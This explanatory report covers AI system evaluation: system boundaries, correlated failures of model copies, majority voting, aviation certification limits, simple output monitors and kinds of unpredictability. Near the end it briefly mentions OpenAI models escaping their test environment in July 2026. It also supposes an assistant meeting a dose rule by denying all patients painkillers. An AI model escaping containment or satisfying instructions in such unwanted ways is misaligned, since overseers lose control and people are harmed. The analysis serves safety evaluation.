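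Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. There were large gaps even for the better-studied harms, such as how systems represent social groups, where 60 of the 83 evaluations covered only text. The collection was not a systematic sample, but the imbalance between layers was so large that a few missed studies would probably not change it.

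Later work gives only indirect evidence on whether this has improved. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 surveys of AI agents from 2025. Most concentrated on how agents developed, how engineers build them and where companies use them. Some discussed ethics, law or governance, but usually without connecting them to technical design. The comparison doesn't show how many tests anyone ran at each layer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* still presented the three layers as a guide in 2025, which suggests that the framework had lasted but not that evaluators had filled the gaps. Even some studies of finished products remain at the first layer. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, tested ChatGPT with a second model playing a deluded user, which showed how the product responds but not what happens to a person.

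### Where does the system end?

A nurse's workload on the ward depends on a staffing budget, which depends on a government, which depends on voters. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system to include incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces", and they admit that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to draw. Nobody can test political-economic forces before a software release. A boundary this wide also helps anyone who wants to avoid blame, because the vendor can point to the hospital's records, the hospital to its budget, and the government to the vendor.

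Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", so the analyst has to choose its boundary, and some choices are more useful than others. The table applies three possible rules for choosing the boundary to the overdose on the ward, and adds a visitor who brings the patient paracetamol from home.

| What to include | Where the boundary falls | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
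| Whatever can change the hazard | Around the assistant, both sets of records, the nurses, the staffing budget, the vendor's sales targets and the visitor's tablets | The list has no natural end |
| Whatever the evaluator can observe | For the vendor's tester, around the assistant and its logs; for a hospital inspector, around both sets of records and the nurses as well | A party can shrink the system by withholding data |
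| Whatever an accountable party controls | For the vendor, around the assistant; for the hospital, around the assistant's permissions, both sets of records and staffing, but not the visitor's tablets | A hazard can fall between two parties |

The first rule is the best protection against missing a cause, and it would have brought the emergency department into the analysis immediately. But it doesn't help much in deciding where to stop, because almost anything can affect a hazard if the chain of causes is long enough.

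The second rule limits an evaluation to what its tests can support, and every evaluation follows it to some extent. But if the vendor's tester draws the boundary at the assistant's logs, the evaluation excludes the emergency department's records, which explain the overdose. The FAA had the same problem with the 737 MAX. It could not properly assess what it did not know about, and Boeing had the simulator result from which it would have learned more. Evaluators should therefore report what they could not see as a gap in the evidence, rather than assume it is outside the system.

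Leveson and Thomas come closest to the third rule. They advise including in the system the parts that its designers have some control over. At a nuclear power station, engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind, so the release is part of the system and the wind is part of its environment. The engineers must still account for the wind by assuming that it is blowing towards the city.

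Visitors to the ward, like the wind, are part of the environment, and the hospital can't fully control them. It can't search every handbag for tablets, but a nurse can ask patients what they have taken. The system being evaluated should therefore include the nurse's question but not the tablets visitors bring, and the analysts should assume that some patients will answer wrongly.

The third rule also makes it harder to shift blame, because someone must answer for each part inside the boundary. But its result depends on which party the evaluator starts from. If the evaluator starts from the vendor, the missing records are part of the environment, so the vendor must assume the worst about them, for example by having the assistant warn that its total may be incomplete. If the evaluator starts from the hospital, the records are inside the system and the hospital can connect them. The hospital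 is the better starting point for the overdose because it is the smallest organisation that controls every part needed to prevent it.

A party can also give up control. If the hospital hires a contractor to run its emergency department, it may no longer control those records, and a strict reading of the rule would let it leave them out. But the hospital chose the contract and could have required the contractor to share the records. The rule should therefore cover whatever a party could reasonably have kept under its control, so that parties don't have an incentive to outsource.

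The most sensible procedure uses all three rules in turn. The evaluator lists what can change the hazard, finds the smallest accountable party that controls enough of the list to prevent the hazard, and draws the boundary there. For anything outside the boundary, the evaluator writes down an assumption about the worst that could happen. The evaluator also reports as a gap anything inside the boundary that they could not observe.

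Sometimes no such party exists. Neither carmaker controls both of the cars that swerve into each other, and neither firm in the pricing experiment controls the market. Drawing the boundary around one company would leave out the cause of the harm. The evaluator has to widen the boundary to include a body that could set a common rule, such as a road safety regulator or a competition authority. If that body has no power to act, or doesn't know that it needs to, the evaluator should record this as a fault in the system, just as they would record a missing sensor.

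## Can the risk of a system be calculated from its parts?

Once an evaluator has decided what a system includes, the easiest way to estimate its risk would be to combine failure rates already measured for its parts, as engineers have long done for pumps, valves and relays. This can only work for the probability part of risk, because the severity of a part's failure depends on what surrounds it. Even for probability, the usual calculation relies on an assumption that often fails for AI models.

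### Chains and backups

Parts are in series when the system works only if all of them work. Suppose one agent reads an invoice, a second matches it to an order, a third checks the tax and a fourth makes the payment. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the textbook rule is

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each agent is 75 per cent reliable, the chain handles 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, of invoices correctly.

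Parts are redundant when one of them is enough. Suppose two checkers read every payment and either can stop it, so a bad payment gets through only if both miss it. If they miss bad payments with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the rule is

P(both miss) = q₁ × q₂

Two checkers that each miss 5 per cent would together miss 0.25 per cent, or one bad payment in 400.

Both rules assume that failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that both checkers miss a payment is always the probability that the first misses it multiplied by the probability that the second misses it given that the first has. Measuring the second probability requires testing the checkers together. If their failures are independent, the engineer can use the second checker's ordinary failure rate instead.

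The assumption that parts fail independently is wrong when they share a cause of failure. Two pumps on one power supply both stop if the supply fails, and two checkers that run the same model may misread the same clause. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Without independence, the failure rates of the parts can leave the system's reliability almost completely open. Take 100 invoices, with each of the four agents failing on 25. If they all fail on different invoices, something goes wrong with every invoice and the chain never succeeds. If they all fail on the same 25, the other 75 go through. For m parts, the general limits are

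max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

For the four agents, this gives anything from 0 to 75 per cent.

The range for a chain shrinks quickly as its parts become more reliable. Four agents that are each 99 per cent reliable form a chain that is between 96 and 99 per cent reliable, however their failures overlap, so it hardly matters whether the failures are independent. Most of the value of a backup, however, can depend on independence. Two checkers that each miss 5 per cent of errors may together miss anything from none to the full 5 per cent, and at 5 per cent the second checker is useless.

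### Two copies of one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often AI agents fail together. In its main experiment, one agent handed its work to another on 18,000 missions from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results, so no AI judge could add errors. The first agent always ran Mistral Small (24 billion parameters). The second ran one of three models, each on 6,000 missions.

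| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small again | 39% | 37% | 90% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, from the same company | 39% | 51% | 74% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, from another company | 38% | 37% | 79% | 107 |

With two copies of Mistral Small, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. Both failed on 36.3 per cent of all missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

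The odds ratio is how many times higher the second agent's odds of failing were when the first had failed. Changing the model lowered it a great deal, though 107 is still far above the 1 that independence would give. Once the model was different, changing the company made no clear difference. The gap between 131 and 107 is small enough to be chance, and the overlap in the fourth column suggests the opposite. The overlap is misleading here because Ministral is a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers the overlap even if its failures are just as closely tied to its partner's.

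Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that dependence would fall from the same model to a different model from the same company, and fall again with a model from a different company. They report that the second fall did not occur. They tested only one model of each kind, so a buyer can't conclude from this that the supplier never matters.

Since the second agent worked from the first one's output, a bad handoff could explain some of the overlap. But in smaller experiments, where the agents received each mission separately and never saw each other's work, copies of Mistral Small still both failed on about 83 to 85 per cent of the missions where either failed.

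When two parts tend to fail on the same missions, one is less useful as a backup for the other, but a chain that needs both succeeds more often than it would if their failures were independent. If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have succeeded on 38 per cent of missions. They both succeeded on 60 per cent, because failures that coincide spoil fewer missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this holds for any two parts whose failures tend to coincide. Their advice never to multiply the reliabilities of parts that share a model is therefore too broad, since multiplying underestimates the reliability of a chain of two. Multiplying is dangerous when it is used to claim credit for a second checker, because it overstates the protection the checker adds.

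For an idea of the stakes, return to the two checkers that each miss 5 per cent of bad payments. If x is the share that both miss, a 90 per cent overlap means

x / (0.05 + 0.05 − x) = 0.9

so x is about 4.7 per cent. Instead of one bad payment in 400, about one in 21 gets through. This borrows only the ratio, for illustration. The agents in the experiment failed on more than a third of their missions, and nobody has shown that agents that fail 5 per cent of the time overlap as much.

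The experiment has other limits. Replacing a model changes both which mistakes the agent makes and how good it is, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The missions covered only two kinds of business, and the main models were mid-sized, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones. Some of the overlap probably comes from the missions themselves, because if one kind of task is too hard for any model of this size, all of them will fail on it, whoever made them.

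A smaller experiment in the same study shows a more basic problem with calculating risk from parts, which is that a part's failure rate can depend on its partner. Mistral Small failed on 37 per cent of missions when it received work from another copy of itself, but on only 5.9 per cent when it received work from Grok 4.5, a much stronger model. An engineer would therefore have no single failure rate for Mistral Small to put into the formula.

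### Measuring parts together

One approach is to measure how often some of the parts succeed together and calculate only what follows from those measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of a model on 717 missions and recorded how often each copy, and each pair, succeeded. They then searched every pattern of joint success and failure consistent with those figures, allowing for sampling error, for the one in which all four copies succeeded together least often. This gave a guaranteed minimum of 24.6 per cent of missions. Including the joint success rates of each group of three raised the minimum to 41.2 per cent. All four copies actually succeeded on 53.3 per cent of missions.

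This is sound but requires a lot of testing. Someone who has run all four agents on the same missions can just count how often they all succeed, so the method is most useful when nobody has run the full system but people have run parts of it together.

Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures overlap can save effort, but it can also overstate a system's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three parts. Each part succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5 per cent of the time. From these figures, a common model predicts that all three succeed together 39.2 per cent of the time, but the true rate could be 33.0 per cent. In simulations where the true rate was 33.0 per cent, the fitted model's lower limit should have been at or below that rate 95 per cent of the time. It was there 36 per cent of the time with 250 missions and only 1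 per cent of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number.

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when some hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but they failed together substantially more often than expected. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a vote among three versions would still be five to nine times better than a single version. Using different versions therefore helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. It also gave no protection against a mistake in the requirements, because every programmer had received the same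 ones.

### Three models and a vote

A majority vote among three models tolerates one wrong answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested such a vote in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Each model read each page ten times, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly.

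Their formula for the voting system includes the step that combines the answers, which textbooks often treat as infallible:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × Φ

Here v is the probability that the voting step itself fails, and Φ is the probability that at least two of the three models fail. However many models a designer adds, the system can't fail less often than v. If the models fail independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, then

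Φ = q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃

The table gives the observed failures and the estimated failure rates. The estimates assume that 80 per cent of future requests concern substances with several hazard statements and that the voting step fails one time in 1,000.

| | Failures, one hazard statement | Failures, several hazard statements | Estimated failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
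| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much better than the worst model and better than the middle one, but did not clearly beat the best, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, so the vote could fail only if Gemini and Qwen failed together. If their failures are independent, that happens 0.101 × 0.429, or about 4.3 per cent, of the time. Under the same assumption, with the other two models this weak, the vote beats the best model only if that model fails more than about 8 per cent of the time.

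A team that doesn't know which model is best can still gain from voting, because it avoids the risk of choosing Qwen. But it should compare the vote with the best single model, not the average, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend. They also calculate that if the voting step failed 5 per cent of the time, the system would fail between 8.3 and 10.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than Gemini alone.

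The one vote that failed shows why the voting step needs its own test. After a server error removed Gemini's answer, the software used a fallback rule that required the two remaining models to agree. The formula did not include this rule. One of the two models left out a hazard statement for acetone, so the vote left it out too.

Tunctürk and colleagues also tested how much a shared cause of failure would matter. With a perfect voting step, it raised the upper estimate only from 6.1 to 7.1 per cent. This small increase is limited reassurance, because their calculation defines the shared cause as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model hardly ever failed. The greater danger is that Gemini and Qwen share a weakness that GPT-5-mini lacks. If Qwen failed every time Gemini did, the vote would fail on about 10 per cent of the substances with several statements, even if GPT-5-mini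 were always right.

In the experiment, Gemini and Qwen never failed together, although independence predicts about three such cases. This is almost no evidence about whether the models share weaknesses, because the experiment had only seven substances with several statements each. All of Gemini's failures concerned one of these substances, and Qwen's concerned three. If chance determined which substances each model failed on, there would be no overlap four times in seven.

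Repeating each question ten times also makes the sample look larger than it is. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of separate runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5 per cent and the calculated range for the vote to 4.8–40.7 per cent. These results don't show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable. The team also chose the nine substances by hand. The models may have seen the official classifications in training, so part of the test may have measured memory instead of reading.

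### One in a billion

Aviation engineers also work in the opposite direction, from a tolerable risk for the whole aircraft to a limit for each way it can fail. Under their best-known limit, a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is an effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or the people in or near it, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

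The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10 per cent came from the design of aircraft systems. That left one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. Analysing every hazard jointly was too laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

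10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 of them could have a catastrophic systems failure every 10 million hours and still comply. Dividing the total risk this way doesn't require the failures to be independent, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The calculation assumes 100 possible catastrophic conditions, a number chosen for convenience. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the limit another way using the same number. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. With 100 possible catastrophic conditions, each must occur less than once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. Rushby notes that this reasoning no longer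 fits some modern fleets, which have thousands of aircraft that fly more and last longer. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft safety in service remains acceptable, but warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

Anyone applying this method to an AI agent has to replace 100 with another number. Engineers can examine an aircraft's functions one by one because the set is fairly stable, but an agent that can write and run its own code has no such set. If the true number of catastrophic conditions is 1,000 instead of 100, each limit is ten times too loose.

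Independence matters again one level down, when engineers show that a particular condition meets its limit. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two channels fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one in 100 channel failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate the limit allows.

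The FAA therefore puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Its guidance treats multiple failures as a single failure unless they have been shown to be independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions for failures too implausible to expect. Engineers have to look for shared causes such as a fire, a leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, or one maintenance error repeated on each channel. Under this rule, two copies of a model that check each other would count as one part until someone showed that they fail independently. That is a sensible default for AI, given how often copies of Mistral Small failed together. Two different models would also have to be shown to fail independently.

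Even in aviation, the calculation doesn't cover every risk. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots and maintenance staff, so it asks whether people will notice a problem and can deal with it in time. It also certifies only complete aircraft or engines, which Rushby attributes to the danger of unexpected interactions between systems.

### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

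Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, software receives an assurance level from A to E based on how serious its failure could be for the aircraft. It doesn't receive a share of the one-in-a-billion budget, as a valve does. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The level depends on the software's role in the aircraft, so the same code could need Level A in one place and Level D in another.

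A higher level requires more work from the developer. Rushby counts 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D in the previous edition of the standard. They include reviewing the plans, testing the code and tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. People outside the development team must do some of this work. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* accepts the standard and tells developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

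DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend this position. Metal corrodes and cracks, so engineers can estimate how often a part will break, but software doesn't wear out. If it contains a mistake, the mistake causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances return. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails on the next leap day. Its record until then gives no sign of the mistake, and a backup running the same program would fail at the same moment.

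Other engineers disagree. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically but argue that nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive, so failures still appear random to the user. The industrial standard IEC 61508 reflects this view and recommends statistical testing.

A failure rate can be meaningful for software, but it describes the software together with a particular stream of inputs, so it may change if the inputs change. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

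The FAA says it uses levels because testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible or take far too many tests, so the developer has to reduce mistakes during development. But the objectives all concern whether the software is correct, while the limits for the aircraft concern how often things fail. Rushby examines how more evidence of correctness could justify a lower failure rate.

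Rushby's answer, which builds on work by Littlewood and others, is that the evidence makes it more likely that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software never fails, so

P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first term to 1 and require extensive random testing to show that it fails on fewer than about one demand in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second term to 1 and rely on the development process to make imperfection very unlikely. Rushby doubts that Level A alone reduces the chance of imperfection to one in a billion and suspects that extensive testing of the whole aircraft also helps.

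### What this implies for a learned component

Aviation's argument doesn't apply to today's language models. People have already seen these models fail, so nobody can claim that one is probably perfect. Developers also can't trace a requirement such as "never recommend more than 4 grams a day" to particular parameters, as they would trace it to lines of code. More paperwork for a higher assurance level wouldn't solve either problem.

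Developers can still use the nuclear approach, which is to assume that the model is imperfect and measure how often it fails on the kind of input it will receive in use. A learned model can also fail as systematically as ordinary software. In the chemicals experiment, all of Gemini's failures involved one substance, so its overall failure rate would be a poor guide for someone who asks mainly about that substance.

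Measured failure rates of around one in 1,000 are far higher than one in a billion, and confirming much lower rates takes an enormous amount of testing. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on a learned component alone to prevent a catastrophe. Adding a second learned component helps less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Rushby describes a better addition, a simple monitor that blocks the output when it detects a violation of a safety requirement.

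On the hospital ward, the monitor could be a few lines of ordinary code that add up the paracetamol a patient has received in 24 hours and block any dose that would take the total above 4 grams. Suppose the assistant recommends too much one time in 1,000, and the hospital judges that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. The probability that a recommendation is excessive and gets through is then at most one in a million.

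This multiplication is valid, unlike the earlier ones. A merely reliable monitor might fail on the same patients who confuse the assistant, but a perfect one catches every excess. The chance that the monitor is perfect therefore doesn't depend on which patients confuse the assistant. Rushby adds that designers must also consider false alarms, which on the ward would leave patients in pain.

To count as perfect, the monitor must meet the ward's actual needs, not just the written specification. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. If the hospital's monitor reads only the ward's own record, it can miss the emergency department's doses even if its code passes every review. Such a monitor has no chance of being perfect, so the one-in-a-million figure is invalid.

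## What makes an AI system unpredictable, and how is that measured?

If the hospital's monitor is perfect, staff know that no recommendation above the daily limit will get through, but they still don't know what the assistant will recommend to a particular patient tomorrow. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Under this definition, the answer must be available when people deploy the system, so showing afterwards that an output followed logically from the system's workings doesn't make it predictable.

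Correct outcomes can be unpredictable too. Suppose the hospital tells the assistant to keep every patient under the limit, and the assistant does this by recommending no paracetamol to anyone who came through the emergency department. It has followed its instructions, but nobody expected this and the patients are in pain. Taddeo and colleagues argue that a deployed system could produce formally correct but unwanted outcomes like this even if nobody could find an error in its design or development.

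*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, discusses predictability alongside understandability, which requires a system to act for reasons people can understand. A system can have one without the other. A nurse who has watched the assistant for a year may predict its recommendations well without knowing how it works. An engineer can understand a lottery machine completely and still not predict the numbers. UNIDIR's press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), describes "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. According to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, Holland Michel recommends a common taxonomy and standard metrics. Part of the ambiguity comes from using the word "predictable" for several different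 problems.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

Chance variation is the difference between runs of the same request. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load can alter the output even when the temperature is zero. A tester can measure chance variation by sending the same request many times.

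A system can be perfectly repeatable and still be sensitive to small changes. The assistant might recommend 1 gram whenever a nurse types "another gram?" and nothing whenever the nurse types "one more gram?" Weather is the classic example. *Limits to prediction*, a text mainly about forecasting people's lives, explains that any imprecision in measurements limits the accuracy of forecasts, and that this problem worsens further into the future. Similarly, if an agent takes 50 steps and each depends on the one before, a small difference at the start has many chances to grow. Testers measure this sensitivity by rewording requests without changing their meaning.

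Failure in unfamiliar conditions is harder to test for. An assistant trained on adults' records may cope with any wording on an adult ward but fail on a children's ward. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) traces unpredictability in systems that learn from data mainly to unrepresentative training data and to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training examples. Both affect "frozen" systems that no longer learn, so a hospital can't solve the problem by refusing updates. It can test the assistant on children's records before using it on a children's ward, but it can't collect test cases for situations no one has anticipated.

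An observer's lack of knowledge is different because it can disappear without any change to the system. Suppose the assistant halves the dose whenever a patient's weight is missing from the record. The half doses seem random to a nurse who doesn't know this rule, but the programmer who wrote it can predict every one. With large neural networks, even the developers may not know enough to predict what the system will do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that these networks are so opaque that it is prohibitively difficult to predict reliably how they will react across varied scenarios.

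These problems need different remedies. Lowering the temperature makes an assistant more repeatable but doesn't prepare it for children. Telling the nurse about missing weights removes one kind of surprise, but more information doesn't help predict a fair coin toss.

### Can anyone predict a smarter system?

A system's predictability also depends on how detailed the prediction is. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win.

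Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses this example to support a more general claim, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system.
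4. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

The argument is weakest where it infers intelligence from the ability to predict. Someone with a copy of a chess program can learn each of its moves in advance by running the copy on the same position, without becoming a better player. Yampolskiy might not count this as prediction, since the paper also cites Stephen Wolfram's view that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them. Running a copy in isolation is still useful to a developer who wants to know what a system will do before it does any harm, but the developer has to guess which situations to try.

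The proof is also compatible with people predicting some of a smarter system's decisions. For example, a beginner can often see that a chess champion is about to recapture a queen. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, an online encyclopedia, as saying that an AI less competent than a human overall could still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical predictions are possible and that people can often predict outcomes without knowing the steps. His paper includes replies to the idea that a superintelligent future is unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if people shape a superintelligence's values, they may be able to predict roughly what kind of world it will create. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. In a mathematical precedent,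 Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes become predictable when described more coarsely, even though nobody can predict their details by a shortcut.

However, people can predict an outcome from a system's goal only if they know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew what winning at chess meant. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Greater capability may only make it better at hitting them. People who were wrong about such a system's goal would make confident but mistaken predictions.

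The proof does not support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, because people can sometimes guarantee a limit without predicting what happens within it. The hospital's monitor can block an excessive dose without predicting the assistant's recommendations, and it would block the same doses from a much cleverer assistant. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. An engineer can still prove that a particular program of a few lines adds up doses correctly.

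Listing what a system could do may also be easier than predicting what it will do. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an article on whether AI is "unpredictable or unprestatable", argues that current systems are partly unpredictable but that people can still specify their space of possibilities in advance. How useful this is depends on the space. The bank assistants in Huyut's experiment could make changes only through 13 tools, so the bank could list every kind of change they might make. An agent that can write and run its own code has far more ways to act. A cleverer system may also find a way around a limit its designers thought was secure, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

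### Predicting when a system will succeed

Most users don't need to know the exact words of a chatbot's answer. They need to know whether it will be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research field around this narrower question. Its formal definition covers everything from one request to the future of the whole AI industry. For a single request, it reduces to

Q = min E[S(p̂(i, s, u), v)]

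Here i is the request, s the system and u the user. The outcome v could be 1 if the answer is correct or safe and 0 if it isn't, and p̂ is a predictor's estimate of the probability that v will be 1. The function S penalises estimates that are far from the outcome, and E averages the penalty over many requests. The minimum is over all the predictors that someone could build with a given amount of data, time and computing power. Q is therefore the average penalty of the best such predictor, and a higher Q means a less predictable system.

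A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. If a system succeeds at random 70 per cent of the time, the best possible estimate is 0.7 for every request, and the average penalty is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

More data can't reduce unpredictability that comes from chance. If failures follow a hidden pattern, though, a better predictor can reduce it. In an imagined example from the same work, six self-driving systems each perform at 62.5 per cent. One gets worse as roads become more winding, another as fog thickens, and two are affected by both. A simple formula can predict how these four will perform. The other two have no obvious pattern, and a more complex predictor might or might not find one.

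Under this definition, predictability depends on the observer, since a bigger budget can make an apparently random system predictable. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Q is not a useful goal on its own. The proposal is to pursue good performance and predictability together, and to look for a system's validity envelope, the largest set of situations in which it performs well enough and people can predict its performance accurately enough. A car whose envelope excludes winding roads could still be useful to someone who lives on a plain.

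Predictions can come from people, the system itself or a separate model trained on past results. In one early test, Burnell and colleagues predicted whether AI agents would complete navigation tasks in a competition. Predictions based on each agent's average success rate had a Brier score of 0.176, where 0 is perfect. Adding details of the tasks improved the score to 0.148, and just three details (the reward's size, distance and position) gave a score nearly as good, 0.154. Most of the predictive power still came from knowing which agent was attempting the task.

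Zhou and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict when four versions of GPT-3 would fail at tidying up data. They rejected every task to which this model gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The success rate was 69 per cent on the remaining tasks, compared with 55 per cent on all tasks. GPT-3's own confidence predicted failures slightly better, but using it required running GPT-3 on each task first.

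These were old models tested on a narrow task. Zhou and colleagues (2024) later tested GPT and LLaMA models on a wider range of tasks and found that human judgements of difficulty predicted the models' errors fairly well. Yet people made poor use of these judgements when they had to spot the errors. Observers may therefore have the information they need and still not benefit from it, which is a good reason to build error prediction into the software.

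### Two agents with the same success rate

Rabanser and colleagues turn these ideas into twelve measures for AI agents, divided into four groups. They chose the groups by looking for concerns that recur in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking. They call the whole set "reliability", using the word more broadly than engineers usually do.

| Group | Measure | What the testers examine |
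| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other use of resources vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, compared with normal success |
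| | Environment | Success after data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | Success when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
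| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were |

For outcome consistency, the testers run each of T tasks several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. The score is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time on 100 tasks, so ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them. Agent A always fails the same 20 tasks and passes the rest. Its chance of success on each task, p, is therefore either 0 or 1, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks gives it a score of 1. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

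An observer who knows only the overall success rate would estimate 80 per cent for every task and get an average Brier score of 0.16 with either agent. After learning which tasks A fails, the observer could predict A perfectly, but nobody could average better than 0.16 with B. A's consistency therefore helps only an observer who knows which tasks it fails. If the next task is new, the observer also needs to know what A's 20 failures have in common.

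The agents also need different repairs. Running B again would fix four failures in five, if someone noticed them. Running A again would never help, and a second copy of A would be useless as a backup. The users of A could send those 20 tasks to a person instead. (Whether a predictable failure is morally preferable is a separate question.)

Testing takes many runs, because a small number makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With five runs per task, B would succeed every time by luck on about a third of its tasks, and those tasks would look perfectly consistent. B's expected score would be about 0.49.

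### Confidence that is right on average

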